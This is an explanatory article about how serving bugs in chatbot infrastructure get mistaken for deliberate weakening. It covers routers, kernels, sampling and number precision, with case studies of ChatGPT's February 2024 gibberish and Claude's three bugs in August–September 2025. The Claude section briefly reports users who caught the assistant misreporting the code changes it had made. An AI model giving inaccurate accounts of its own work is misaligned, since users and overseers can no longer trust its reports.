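# Inference infrastructure bugs mistaken for changes in chatbot behavior or policy

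## How a chatbot's answer is produced and where it can change

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is an online service built around a large language model. Training sets the model's weights, often many billions of numbers, which determine how likely each possible next word is after any given text. Inference is the process of running the trained model to produce an answer, and it uses the weights without changing them.

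Regular users of these services report that the answers get worse. The menu shows the same model name as last week and they type the same question, but the reply is shorter, or wrong where it used to be right, or a refusal. Many conclude that the company has "nerfed" the model. The word comes from video games, where players use it for a rule change that makes a weapon or character less powerful. Applied to chatbots, it means that the developer has deliberately weakened a model without telling anyone. Users can see that the answers are weaker, but they are guessing that the company did this deliberately and secretly. Companies deny it. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reproduces a notice in which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, blamed bugs for a period of bad answers and said that it does not deliberately lower quality when demand is high.

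Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot of the weights. Some older models also have a shorter alias that points to the newest dated snapshot, so a program that uses the alias can receive new weights without any change to its own code. A full ID prevents this, but Anthropic says the infrastructure around the weights can still change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It tells programmers who notice odd behavior from a stable ID that an update to this infrastructure is the most likely cause. Outsiders can't inspect the weights to check the company's account.

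### What reaches the model

The user's question is often a small part of what the model receives. Software around the model, called the harness, assembles a longer text called the prompt. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Codex sends general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a note on which folders it may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The user's message comes last. OpenAI's server then arranges these pieces and adds a system message whose content it controls. Each piece has a role that determines its weight, and "system" ranks highest, so the user neither writes nor sees some of the most influential text in the prompt.

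The prompt also has to contain the conversation so far. Codex resends the earlier messages and tool results with every new turn, so the prompt keeps growing and could soon fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can handle in one call. Bolin explains that past a set threshold, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the full history with a shorter list of items that represents it. Any details lost in this step are no longer available to the model.

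Much of this outer layer can change while the weights stay the same. The company can reword the system message, add a tool, or compact the conversation sooner. A bug can drop half the history, making the model seem forgetful. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about its programming tool to changes in this outer layer and found its inference layer unaffected.

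Before the model processes a prompt, software converts it into tokens, each represented by a number. The software also inserts markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, using a format called a chat template. Templates differ between models. If the software uses the wrong one, the model still receives every word of the conversation, but in a different format from the one used in its training.

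### Router and batch

The request now travels to a data centre, where a router assigns it to a server. *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (Sisodia, 2026) surveys the factors in this choice. A router may choose a server that has recently processed the same opening text and still holds the results, unless that server already has a long queue. Some routers use a small trained model to predict which server will answer fastest, based on the length of the prompt and the state of each queue. Two identical requests sent a minute apart can therefore easily go to different servers.

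A chatbot can also run on different kinds of hardware. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Claude runs on three families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimizations. Anthropic aims to give users the same quality on all of them. Engineers therefore have to keep several implementations of the same model equivalent, and a mistake in one affects only the people whose requests are sent to it. Anthropic also describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tend to go to the server that handled the first one. As a result, one user can repeatedly get poor answers from a faulty server while a colleague with the same subscription notices nothing.

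In some products, the router chooses between models as well as servers, so a user may get an answer from a different model even though each model's weights stay fixed.

On the server, a program called an inference engine sits between the incoming requests and the chip. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in a cache. During decode, it reuses those results to produce the answer one token at a time. To keep an expensive chip busy, the engine handles many users' requests together as a batch. Requests arrive, finish and grow at different rates, so the shape of the batch changes at every step, as *LLM-Emu* (2026) notes. Users can't control this or know whose requests are sharing the chip.

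An operator can also save memory at this point through quantization, which means storing or computing the model's numbers at lower precision. The server then uses a rounded copy of the weights, so the answers may differ even though no one has changed the original weights or trained the model further.

### Why the same sum can give different numbers

The chip mostly multiplies and adds huge quantities of numbers. Small programs called kernels each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Kernels can keep only a limited number of digits, so they have to round.

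Two common number formats are fp32, which uses 32 bits for each number, and bf16, which uses 16 and is faster. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with the number 1.00012. Fp32 stores it with an error of about 0.00000004, while bf16 rounds it to 1 because the next larger number it can hold is about 1.0078.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter, which it never does in exact arithmetic. Another of their examples adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which bf16 rounds up to 1.0078 because that is closer than 1. Adding 0.0016 and 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In fp32, both orders give the same result. A language model adds up thousands of products to get a single value, and does so over and over,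 so there are many chances for small discrepancies.

Yuan and colleagues say the order of addition varies between requests because many parts of a GPU work in parallel, and the order depends on how the chip schedules them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, quotes that explanation and calls it incomplete. The company multiplied the same two tables on a GPU a thousand times and got identical results each time, even though the GPU was working in parallel. It attributes the variation to the number of requests in the batch. When there are many, a kernel can give each core of the chip a whole sum to add from start to finish. When there are few, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits one sum among several cores and combines the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang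 and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from the developers of a widely used inference engine, gives the same account.

The batch explanation seems better for a chatbot service because it accounts for both the identical results in the repeated test and the varying results in practice. Given the same set of requests, the server would produce the same answers. But a single user sends only one of those requests, and the batch size depends on how busy the service is. Server load can therefore change an answer slightly without anyone intending it.

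### From scores to a word

At the end of the computation, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. Call the score of token $i$ $u_i$. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

The number $t$ is the temperature, which the operator or a programmer sets. At $t = 1$ the formula uses the scores as they are. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the tokens with the highest scores, and a higher one makes the probabilities more equal. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so engines instead pick the most likely token every time. At any other temperature the engine draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. Sampling is one reason a service that is working correctly can give a good answer and then a poor one to the same question within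 a minute.

Suppose the model has written "Bees make" and only five tokens could come next (a real vocabulary has tens of thousands). At temperature 1, their probabilities are as follows.

| Next token | Probability | Running total | After top-p of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| honey | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.804 |
| wax | 0.12 | 0.92 | 0.121 |
| a | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.050 |
| nests | 0.025 | 0.995 | 0.025 |
| gravel | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0 |

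At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "honey" would rise from 0.80 to about 0.97. At a temperature of 2, it would fall to 0.53, and the probability of "gravel" would rise from 0.005 to 0.04.

Even at temperature 1, a model sometimes picks a very unlikely token that makes no sense in context. If the chance of this were 1 in 200 at every step, a 500-token answer would have about a 92 percent chance of containing at least one such token, and the model would then have to continue from it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) blames the incoherent text it got from plain sampling on this long tail of tokens, which are each very unlikely but add up to a real risk. It proposes cutting off the tail before sampling.

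Top-k, the older way of doing that, keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens and discards the rest. With $k = 2$, only "honey" and "wax" remain. Their probabilities add up to 0.92, so the engine divides each by 0.92 to make them total 1, giving 0.87 and 0.13. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a fixed $k$ is a problem because sometimes a hundred words would do equally well and sometimes only one would. A small $k$ makes the text bland when many words would fit, while a large $k$ lets in bad candidates when few would, and rescaling then makes those candidates more likely than they were before.

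The method they proposed, top-p, lets the number of survivors vary. It keeps the smallest set of tokens, call it $V$, whose probabilities add up to at least $p$:

$$\sum_{i \in V} p_i \ge p, \qquad p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in V} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in V, \qquad p'_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

With $p = 0.99$, the first three tokens fall short at 0.97. The fourth brings the total to 0.995, so the engine drops "gravel" and divides the other four probabilities by 0.995. The last column of the table shows the result. Anthropic reports typical thresholds of 0.99 or 0.999 for Claude. At 0.999, all five tokens in this example would stay in. Changing one digit in the sampling code can therefore change which words can appear, even though the model's weights stay the same.

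The rounding errors from the chip come back into play here. When "honey" leads by 0.80 to 0.12, a discrepancy in the third decimal place hardly matters. Near-ties are another matter, even at temperature zero, where chance should play no part. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another run of the same model on the same question, "have" came out ahead by 46.65 to 46.64. From that word on, the two answers were building on different sentences. (Whole test scores moved as well, in bf16 far more than in fp32.)

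Such flips replace one plausible word with another, which should improve answers about as often as it worsens them, so there is no obvious reason for them to make answers worse this week than last. A lasting decline requires a larger fault, such as a kernel that returns wrong results. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes a burst of gibberish to that kind of fault.

### The way out

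The engine then turns the chosen tokens back into text. A safety classifier, a separate program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable, may check this text before or while the user sees it, and the service may block or replace text that fails. Some services also check the user's message before the model receives it. If the company tightens the classifier's threshold, or a bug makes it misfire, users will see more refusals and may conclude that the model now refuses more often, even though the model may have written a good answer.

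### Four causes

Something can change at every stage between the question and the answer. Sorting these changes by cause is more useful than sorting them by stage, because the argument about nerfing is about intention, and both accidents and decisions occur at every stage. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cause | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | An unintended error in the software or hardware that runs a trained model or handles its inputs and outputs | After a software update, a tenth of the servers multiply some numbers wrongly. |
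| Setting change | A deliberate change to how a model is run (thinking time, instructions, routing) that leaves the weights alone | To cut costs, the company passes on the last twenty messages of a chat instead of the last fifty. |
| Model update | A replacement of the weights, after further training or with another model | The name in the menu now stands for a version that the company finished training last month. |
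| Policy change | A deliberate change in what the system is meant to do or refuse, by whatever means it is put into effect | The company decides that its chatbot should no longer suggest doses of prescription drugs. |

A policy change is a change in what the company wants the system to do, and it is the only category that overlaps with others. The company can carry it out by rewriting the system prompt, which is also a setting change, or by retraining the model, which is also a model update. A serving fault can't be a policy change, since nobody wanted it. But engineers can introduce a fault while making a deliberate change, in which case the company intended the change but not the effect users noticed.

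In these terms, nerfing would be a setting change or model update that the company knew would weaken the model and did not disclose. The shorter chat history in the table would count if the company knew it would make answers worse and didn't tell users. If the company announced it, it would be an ordinary cost-saving measure that users might reasonably dislike.

A user who sees only the text can't easily tell these causes apart. Someone might paste in a forty-page contract, ask about the risks, and get three vague sentences when the same request produced two pages last week. A bug in the harness may have cut the contract off after page five, or the company may have reduced the thinking time. The company may also have put a new model behind the old name, or decided that its chatbot shouldn't offer anything close to legal advice.

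Probability theory puts this more exactly. For any two causes $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{text})}{P(B \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{text} \mid A)}{P(\text{text} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last fraction is what the user believed beforehand, and the fraction before it measures how much more likely $A$ is than $B$ to produce this text. If both causes are about equally likely to produce it, that fraction is close to 1 and the user's opinion barely changes. Someone who already suspected the company of nerfing will find that the vague answer about the contract fits that suspicion. Some texts are more informative, since a fault is much more likely than any policy to produce a string of nonsense words. But most complaints are about answers that read normally and are merely worse.

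Bugs in inference engines often don't cause a crash. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five open-source engines and found that more than 35 percent had other symptoms. Some of those bugs made the engine slow or freeze, so the share that made answers worse without anyone noticing is smaller. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covered only cases in which the engine reported no error but its output got worse. In 70 such cases that developers had resolved, the most common symptom was text that looked fine but scored lower on standard tests. About 31 percent of the causes were in the engine's general machinery, 26 percent in the way it implemented a particular model, 24 percent in kernels, and 19 percent in numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic. The precision cases are borderline between faults and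 ordinary rounding. The study found its cases by searching public bug reports for words like "accuracy" and "garbage", so the percentages may not carry over to the private systems behind commercial chatbots.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the output text alone gives little indication of where in the engine an error lies. In about half the cases, developers compared the engine with another one, and they often also had to trace the numbers inside the computation. The developers of one engine had access to its code but still spent months on wrong explanations for a drop of nearly 30 percent in a model's test accuracy.

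## The ChatGPT gibberish of February 2024

On the afternoon and evening of Tuesday, 20 February 2024, ChatGPT users posted screenshots of answers that began normally and then turned into gibberish. One user had asked GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, whether sheer curtains can hang over blackout curtains. The full reply is in *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. It opens with sound advice about a double curtain rod, but the third paragraph mentions "window topography", a later passage calls the curtains "confections", and the end includes sentences like "A shop stop for trite wares, there are!" The user asked where the answer had gone wrong and got more gibberish.

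Some answers mixed English with Spanish and made-up words. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reproduces one containing the words "Would it glad your clickies to grasp-turn-tooth". Other answers were repetitive. According to Decrypt's *ChatGPT Went ‘Off the Rails’ With Wild Hallucinations* (2024), a Reddit user asked for a synonym for "overgrown" and got the word "overgrown" more than 30 times in a row.

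At 6:40 p.m. Eastern time, OpenAI posted on its status page that it was investigating. It said seven minutes later that it had identified the issue, and at 7:59 p.m. that it was monitoring the situation. The end time is less clear. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* puts OpenAI's all-clear at 11:14 a.m. on Wednesday, but the status page entry now shows a time equivalent to 2:14 a.m. The later time is probably right, because Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) also reports that more than 16 hours passed before the all-clear. The repair itself may have come earlier, though Gizmodo saw complaints still arriving in the early morning. OpenAI published its explanation at about 8 p.m. on Wednesday, 25 hours after the first notice.

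### What people thought was wrong

Until then the public knew only the symptoms, which many people described in medical terms, asking whether ChatGPT was having a stroke or had lost its mind. Jeffrey's *Forget hallucinations, ChatGPT has developed full blown dementia* collected more theories, some of them jokes: the model was becoming sentient, the singularity had arrived, or the whole thing was a hoax with OpenAI in on it. Some skeptics accused users of prompting the nonsense themselves, and asked why the screenshots left out the start of the conversation and any custom instructions. Deliberate prompting could explain a single screenshot, but it is a poor explanation for so many strangers having the same trouble on the same evening.

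Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and a critic of language models, ran a poll on X about the cause. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) reports that most respondents guessed "corrupted weights", while others suspected hackers or hardware. Marcus, in *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, refused to guess and called for technology that is easier to inspect and debug. The corrupted-weights guess was sensible, though wrong if OpenAI's account is right. A server with a damaged copy of the weights could produce much the same text as one that does the arithmetic wrongly, and only someone inside the company could check which it was.

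Another theory was that OpenAI had set the temperature too high. Popular Science mentions this theory but could not verify it, and *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024) also reports it. A high temperature would explain the invented words and the drift between languages, but it explains the loops less well. Repeating a phrase of about four tokens thirty times takes about 120 choices, and even if the expected token had a 95 percent chance each time, the odds against getting all of them would be almost 500 to 1. The probabilities at those steps must have heavily favored one token, whereas a high temperature makes probabilities more even.

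Deliberate weakening doesn't seem to have been a popular theory that night. Users suspect nerfing only when a company might plausibly want to give the answers they see, for instance because those answers are shorter and cost less. Filling a user's screen with "and it is" doesn't save the company money.

### Why it wasn't hallucination

One Reddit user wrote that GPT-4 had gone into "full hallucination mode", and Decrypt used the phrase "mass hallucinations" even in an article that quoted OpenAI's explanation. "Hallucination" usually means a plausible false statement, such as a confident summary of a court case that never took place. The sentence about trite wares isn't false, because it makes no claim. Decrypt's definition also includes answers that depart from the user's instructions or the context, which is broad enough to cover the gibberish and nearly every other malfunction.

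The stronger reason to distinguish the gibberish from hallucination is that they have different causes. A model can hallucinate while the servers work perfectly, because kernels that apply the weights correctly can still produce untrue text. To reduce such errors, a developer might train the model further or let it look things up. On 20 February, by OpenAI's account, the kernels produced incorrect results, so repairing the code fixed the problem without further training.

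Some of the errors reported that night could have come from the bug or been ordinary mistakes. A reader commenting on Jeffrey's article had asked ChatGPT to count the days between dates, and it gave February 32 days. A user in Decrypt's article asked for a picture of a dog in a field and got a cat. Language models made mistakes like these on ordinary days too, so the bug may not have caused either one.

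Even people who knew about the bug sometimes blamed the model. Decrypt took the episode as a reminder that the models behind AI tools "can change without notice", though nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that the model had changed. *ChatGPT Glitch Disrupts User Interactions with Nonsensical Outputs* (2024), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, has machine-generated labels that correctly classify the episode as unintentional but also as a "lack of capability or robustness", even though GPT-4's weights were presumably as capable during the episode as they had been the day before.

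### OpenAI's seven sentences

In a seven-sentence explanation, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "an optimization to the user experience" had introduced a bug. An optimization usually makes software faster or cheaper to run, but OpenAI didn't say what it was trying to improve. The serving fault evidently began with a deliberate change. Mail & Guardian's *‘Haunted’ ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) calls the change a "software tweak", and outsiders could say little more about it.

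The second and third sentences give lay readers background on sampling and tokens. In the fourth, OpenAI says the bug was in the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. In the fifth, it says the model chose "slightly wrong numbers" and compares the result to being lost in translation.

Taken literally, "slightly wrong" is a strange description of a token's number, which is only its place in a list where neighbors need not have related meanings. If "rod" were number 8,120, number 8,121 might be "Tuesday". A system that was always off by one would produce gibberish from the first word, but the user with the curtains got several good sentences first. "Slightly wrong" makes more sense as a description of the scores or probabilities used to choose the next token. Gizmodo seems to have understood it that way, since its paraphrase has "probabilities" where OpenAI wrote "numbers".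 But OpenAI didn't clarify this, and a fault that only occasionally picked the wrong token would also fit.

OpenAI wrote that inference kernels "produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". These kernels are unrelated to the kernel of an operating system, although the shared name confused some readers. A configuration could mean the type of GPU, or the number of GPUs that together run one copy of a model. Kernels often depend on such details, so a kernel that works on one setup can give wrong results on another. OpenAI said that it rolled out a fix and confirmed that the incident was over.

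### How wrong scores become fluent nonsense

Commenters on *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, offered several explanations. Hans Adler wrote, as if OpenAI had said so, that the company had run its computations with insufficient precision. OpenAI had said only that the results were incorrect. Daniel Barkalow guessed that the system was rounding many tiny probabilities down to zero. That would remove rare words, so it would explain the loops far better than the invented words.

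A commenter called SusanC passed on a theory that the code divided by the wrong number, a mistake that would have done no harm until somebody changed the number of GPUs. She added that, as far as she knew, nobody had a convincing explanation. There is no evidence that this happened, but invented figures can show how it would work. Suppose a kernel should divide every score by 8, but a programmer has made it divide by the number of GPUs. On eight GPUs, the answers are correct and every test passes. On 16 GPUs, every score is half as large as it should be, and on four GPUs, twice as large.

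Now suppose the model has written "Hang the sheer curtains on a", and only four tokens could come next. The softmax formula gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Correct score | 8 GPUs (correct) | 16 GPUs (scores halved) | 4 GPUs (scores doubled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rod | 6 | 81.6% | 65.2% | 95.3% |
| rail | 4.5 | 18.2% | 30.8% | 4.7% |
| confection | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | under 0.01% |
| the | −3 | 0.01% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

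Halving the scores raises the chance of "confection" from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 31. The chance of "the", which would break the grammar, stays below 1 in 100. A model usually gives ungrammatical tokens very low scores, while many nouns are at least conceivable after "a", so a moderate error ruins the meaning sooner than the grammar. Jerry Packard, another commenter on Language Log, saw this pattern in the real outputs and compared it to fluent aphasia, a disorder in which people speak in largely grammatical sentences that make little sense.

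The model cannot remove a wrong word such as "confection" once it has written it, so it generates the rest of the answer from text that includes the mistake. This makes more strange words likely even with correct arithmetic, and the arithmetic was still wrong. This could be why so many answers started well and got steadily worse. It also suggests why starting a new conversation was worth trying. In an old conversation, the earlier gibberish is still part of the prompt, and even a server working correctly would have to continue from it.

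Doubling the scores has the opposite effect. The model almost always picks the likeliest token, and Holtzman and colleagues, who proposed top-p, found that text produced this way tends to repeat itself. In this invented example, one programming mistake could cause word salad on some servers and endless repetition on others. Halving every score is mathematically the same as setting the temperature to 2, so the people who suspected the temperature may have been close to the right effect, even though OpenAI didn't mention that setting in its explanation.

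### Why only some users saw it

OpenAI's reference to certain configurations implies that other servers were working correctly, and user reports fit that. Digital Trends noted that some people had no trouble with ChatGPT. It thought the problem was related to GPT-4, but OpenAI didn't confirm that only one model was affected. On the developer forum, one user got nonsense in reply to almost every prompt, opened a new conversation that went wrong within four prompts, and then opened another that worked. The last conversation may have gone to a healthy server, or OpenAI may have repaired the faulty one by then.

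The problem apparently also affected ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies, since Gizmodo found a post from someone who had it there. That is only one post, but there is no reason to expect a hardware-dependent fault to vary by subscription price unless OpenAI keeps separate servers for its business customers.

Journalists at Gizmodo and 404 Media tried ChatGPT the next morning and found nothing wrong. That alone is weak evidence that the repair was complete, because if a tenth of conversations were still going to bad servers, a reporter who opened five conversations would have a 59 percent chance of seeing only normal answers.

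### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI's explanation doesn't identify the faulty kernel, what it computed, which GPU configurations were involved, or what share of requests went to them. It also omits the time of the faulty update, and neither the start nor the end of the incident is known. The explanation doesn't cover testing either. The engineers may have tested the new kernels only on configurations where they worked, or they may have measured speed but not the quality of the text. Popular Science asked about the cause before the explanation came out, and OpenAI referred it to the status page.

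OpenAI has explained other failures in more detail. After a four-hour outage in December 2024, it published an account of how a new monitoring system had overloaded the servers' control software. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, quotes the account and praises its technical detail. There seems to be no comparable account of the gibberish, so the kernel error explanation depends on OpenAI's word. The symptoms, the uneven spread and the quick recovery are consistent with a kernel error, but also with several other faults on the same servers.

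### An easy case

Even so, users and engineers could agree at once that something had failed. One screenshot was enough to show that the output was broken, and no instruction or content policy would produce the answer about curtains.

The sudden onset also helped. When many complaints arrive on one afternoon, engineers can start with whatever the company changed that day. They can often undo the latest update before they understand the error. That might be how OpenAI got from "investigating" to "identified" in seven minutes, although it hasn't described the steps. Because the repair came within a day, people could also compare the bad answers with good ones from just before and just after.

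A smaller error in the same kernels might have produced answers that read normally but were somewhat worse. Users would have had no striking examples to post, and OpenAI would have had to work out whether their complaints reflected a real problem. Anthropic's engineers were in roughly that position with Claude in August and September 2025.

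## Three serving bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In August 2025, Claude users began to complain that it had become worse, especially at programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code quality* (2025) quotes a Reddit user whose Claude had ignored its own plan and spoiled the code, and mentions others who caught it misreporting its changes. Any of these could have been an ordinary mistake, so no single screenshot could show that something had broken. At first, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal feedback.

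On 17 September, Anthropic published a postmortem that traced the problems to three separate bugs in its serving systems. A routing bug sent requests to the wrong servers, a corruption bug put stray characters into answers, and a compiler bug made some servers drop the most likely next token. About six weeks passed between the start of the routing bug and the last repair.

Anthropic sells Claude in three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (from largest to smallest), and offers several generations at once. The bugs affected Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3. Customers can use these models through Anthropic's own apps and API (the interface that other companies' programs connect to), or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

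### Six weeks in dates

Anthropic explained the episode in stages. Its first status notice, dated 29 August and preserved on IsDown's outage-monitoring page *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), covered only Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. The second, *Model output quality* (2025), followed on 9 September and added two bugs that had affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. The dates below come from these notices, the postmortem and the launch announcements for a new feature involved in the routing bug.

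| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Anthropic notices that its TPU code sometimes loses the likeliest token, and adds a workaround. |
| 5 August 2025 | The router starts sending about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. |
| 11 August | Engineers merge a change that traces the December problem to a mismatch between number formats. |
| 12 August | Anthropic launches a longer context window for Sonnet 4 on its API and on Bedrock. Misrouting starts on Bedrock. |
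| 25 August | A misconfiguration of the TPU servers starts to corrupt answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. |
| 25 or 26 August | New sampling code goes live without the December workaround and exposes the compiler bug. |
| 27 August | Misrouting starts on Vertex AI. |
| 28 August | The corruption ends for Opus 4.1. |
| 29 August | A load-balancing change sends many more Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic posts its first notice. |
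| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers. |
| 2 September | Anthropic undoes the misconfiguration, which ends the corruption for Sonnet 4. |
| 4 September | Anthropic starts to deploy the routing fix and withdraws the new sampling code from Haiku 3.5. |
| 9 September | Anthropic posts its second notice. |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the new sampling code from Opus 3. |
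| 16 September | The routing fix finishes rolling out on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI. |
| 17 September | Anthropic publishes the postmortem. |
| 18 September | The routing fix finishes rolling out on Bedrock. |

The notices and the postmortem give different end dates for the routing bug. On 9 September, Anthropic listed it as resolved and gave 4 September as its last day. According to the postmortem, Anthropic only began deploying the fix on 4 September and took another twelve days to cover its own platform. Some requests may have been misrouted in that time, but Anthropic gives no figure.

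### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025, Anthropic raised Sonnet 4's context limit from 200,000 tokens to a million for some customers (*Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*, 2025). It set up separate servers for these long requests. On 5 August, a week before the higher limit launched, the router began sending some ordinary short requests to those servers too, and the answers to those requests were worse.

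At first, about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server. On 29 August, engineers made what Anthropic calls a routine change to load balancing, the way the router spreads requests over the available servers. The change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16 percent two days later. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

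Misrouting was much rarer on the two cloud services. On Bedrock, it peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On Vertex AI, it stayed below 0.0004 percent, or four requests in a million. The starting dates fit the launch of the 1M token context window. TestingCatalog's *Claude Sonnet 4 offers 1M token context window* (2025) dates the Bedrock launch to 12 August, the day Anthropic says misrouting began there. The feature reached Vertex AI on 26 August, one day before misrouting began on that service. This match modestly supports Anthropic's account, because the company announced the launch dates before it had an explanation to defend.

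The harm fell more unevenly than the average figures suggest, because Anthropic's routing was sticky and a conversation that landed on a wrong server tended to stay there. If a thousand people each sent 50 messages in one conversation while 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted, 400 of the 50,000 answers would be bad. If the router chose a new server for every message, about 330 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get exactly one. If it always kept a conversation on its first server, eight people would get 50 bad answers each and everyone else would get none. Those eight would be certain that Claude had become useless, but nearly everyone they asked would say it was working fine. The real router was somewhere between these extremes.

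Readers could draw very different conclusions from the 30 percent figure. On the programming forum Hacker News, one commenter thought a single bad message was "basically nothing" and pointed to the 70 percent who had none. Another called 30 percent a huge bug. Either could be right, because Anthropic didn't publish how many bad messages each person got. It was also unclear at first which users the percentage covered. Anthropic's original sentence seems to have referred to all Claude Code users, since commenters quoted it that way on the day, and one objected that including dormant subscribers would make the share look smaller. The current version specifies users who made requests during the period. Anthropic apparently edited the page after publication, which would also explain why a postmortem dated 17 September mentions a repair completed on the 18th.

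Anthropic doesn't explain why short requests did worse on these servers. One Hacker News commenter suspected that the servers compressed stored intermediate results to make room for long texts. Another possibility, from a warning quoted in the same thread, is that the servers used YaRN, which lets a model handle longer texts by rescaling how it represents each token's position. Common versions apply the same rescaling to texts of every length, which can make answers to short ones worse. In *Anthropic full postmortem*, Kellogg (2025) presumed that the long-context servers ran a model with different training. If he is right, the misrouted users got answers from different weights, even though the weights of the model they had chosen hadn't changed. This would still be a serving fault, because the router sent them there by mistake.

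### Thai words in English answers

The corruption bug started on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimization meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An English answer might have Chinese characters or the Thai word for "hello" in the middle of it. Code might contain obvious syntax errors, which usually stop a program from running.

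A reader on Hacker News wondered how a person could introduce such a bug into a model produced by automated training. Others replied that people still write the code that runs the model. In the earlier "Bees make" example, "gravel" had a probability of 0.005. If an optimization wrongly raised that to 0.5, the engine would pick "gravel" about half the time. A real vocabulary includes tokens from many languages, so the favored token could just as easily be Thai.

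Top-p sampling would not exclude "gravel", because the word would now have a high probability. Kellogg summarized the bug as the software choosing low-probability tokens, but Anthropic's wording suggests that the probabilities were already wrong before the software chose a token.

The corruption affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September. It didn't affect Bedrock or Vertex AI. Anthropic's notice of 29 August is almost certainly about the same bug, because it covers the same Opus models and nearly the same dates. In it, Anthropic blamed an update to its inference software and warned of "lower intelligence", malformed answers and trouble with tools in Claude Code. Anthropic said the Opus 4.1 problem lasted from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, which Willison calculates as 56.5 hours in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

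The corruption in Opus 4 probably lasted at least a day longer than the postmortem indicates, because Anthropic was still undoing the update for that model on 29 August. Sonnet 4 kept the bad configuration until 2 September, the day Anthropic says it identified the issue. The engineers may have withdrawn the update from Opus 4.1 because its answers were bad, without yet knowing the cause or that Sonnet 4 had the same problem.

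### A repair that exposed the compiler bug

Claude is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more. The probabilities for the next token are then on different chips, and the software has to sort them across chips. In December 2024, engineers discovered that on TPUs this process occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the engine should always pick that token. They added a workaround for that case.

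The cause was a mismatch between number formats. Anthropic's code computed the probabilities in bf16, but the part of a TPU that handles such operations works in the more precise fp32. By default, XLA, the compiler that translates the code into instructions for the chip, may carry out some operations in fp32 to save time, so one step could compare precise numbers while another compared rounded ones.

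PyTorch's *Precision tutorial* gives the example of 1.00390625, which fp32 can store but bf16 rounds to 1. Suppose "honey" has that score and "wax" has a score of 1. A step that runs in fp32 ranks "honey" first, while a step that runs in bf16 treats the two as tied and may pick "wax". If the sampling code relies on both steps picking the same token, "honey" can drop out altogether. Anthropic reports that this sometimes happened to the most likely token. XLA's default setting allowed this behavior, which Anthropic's engineers had mistaken for a compiler bug.

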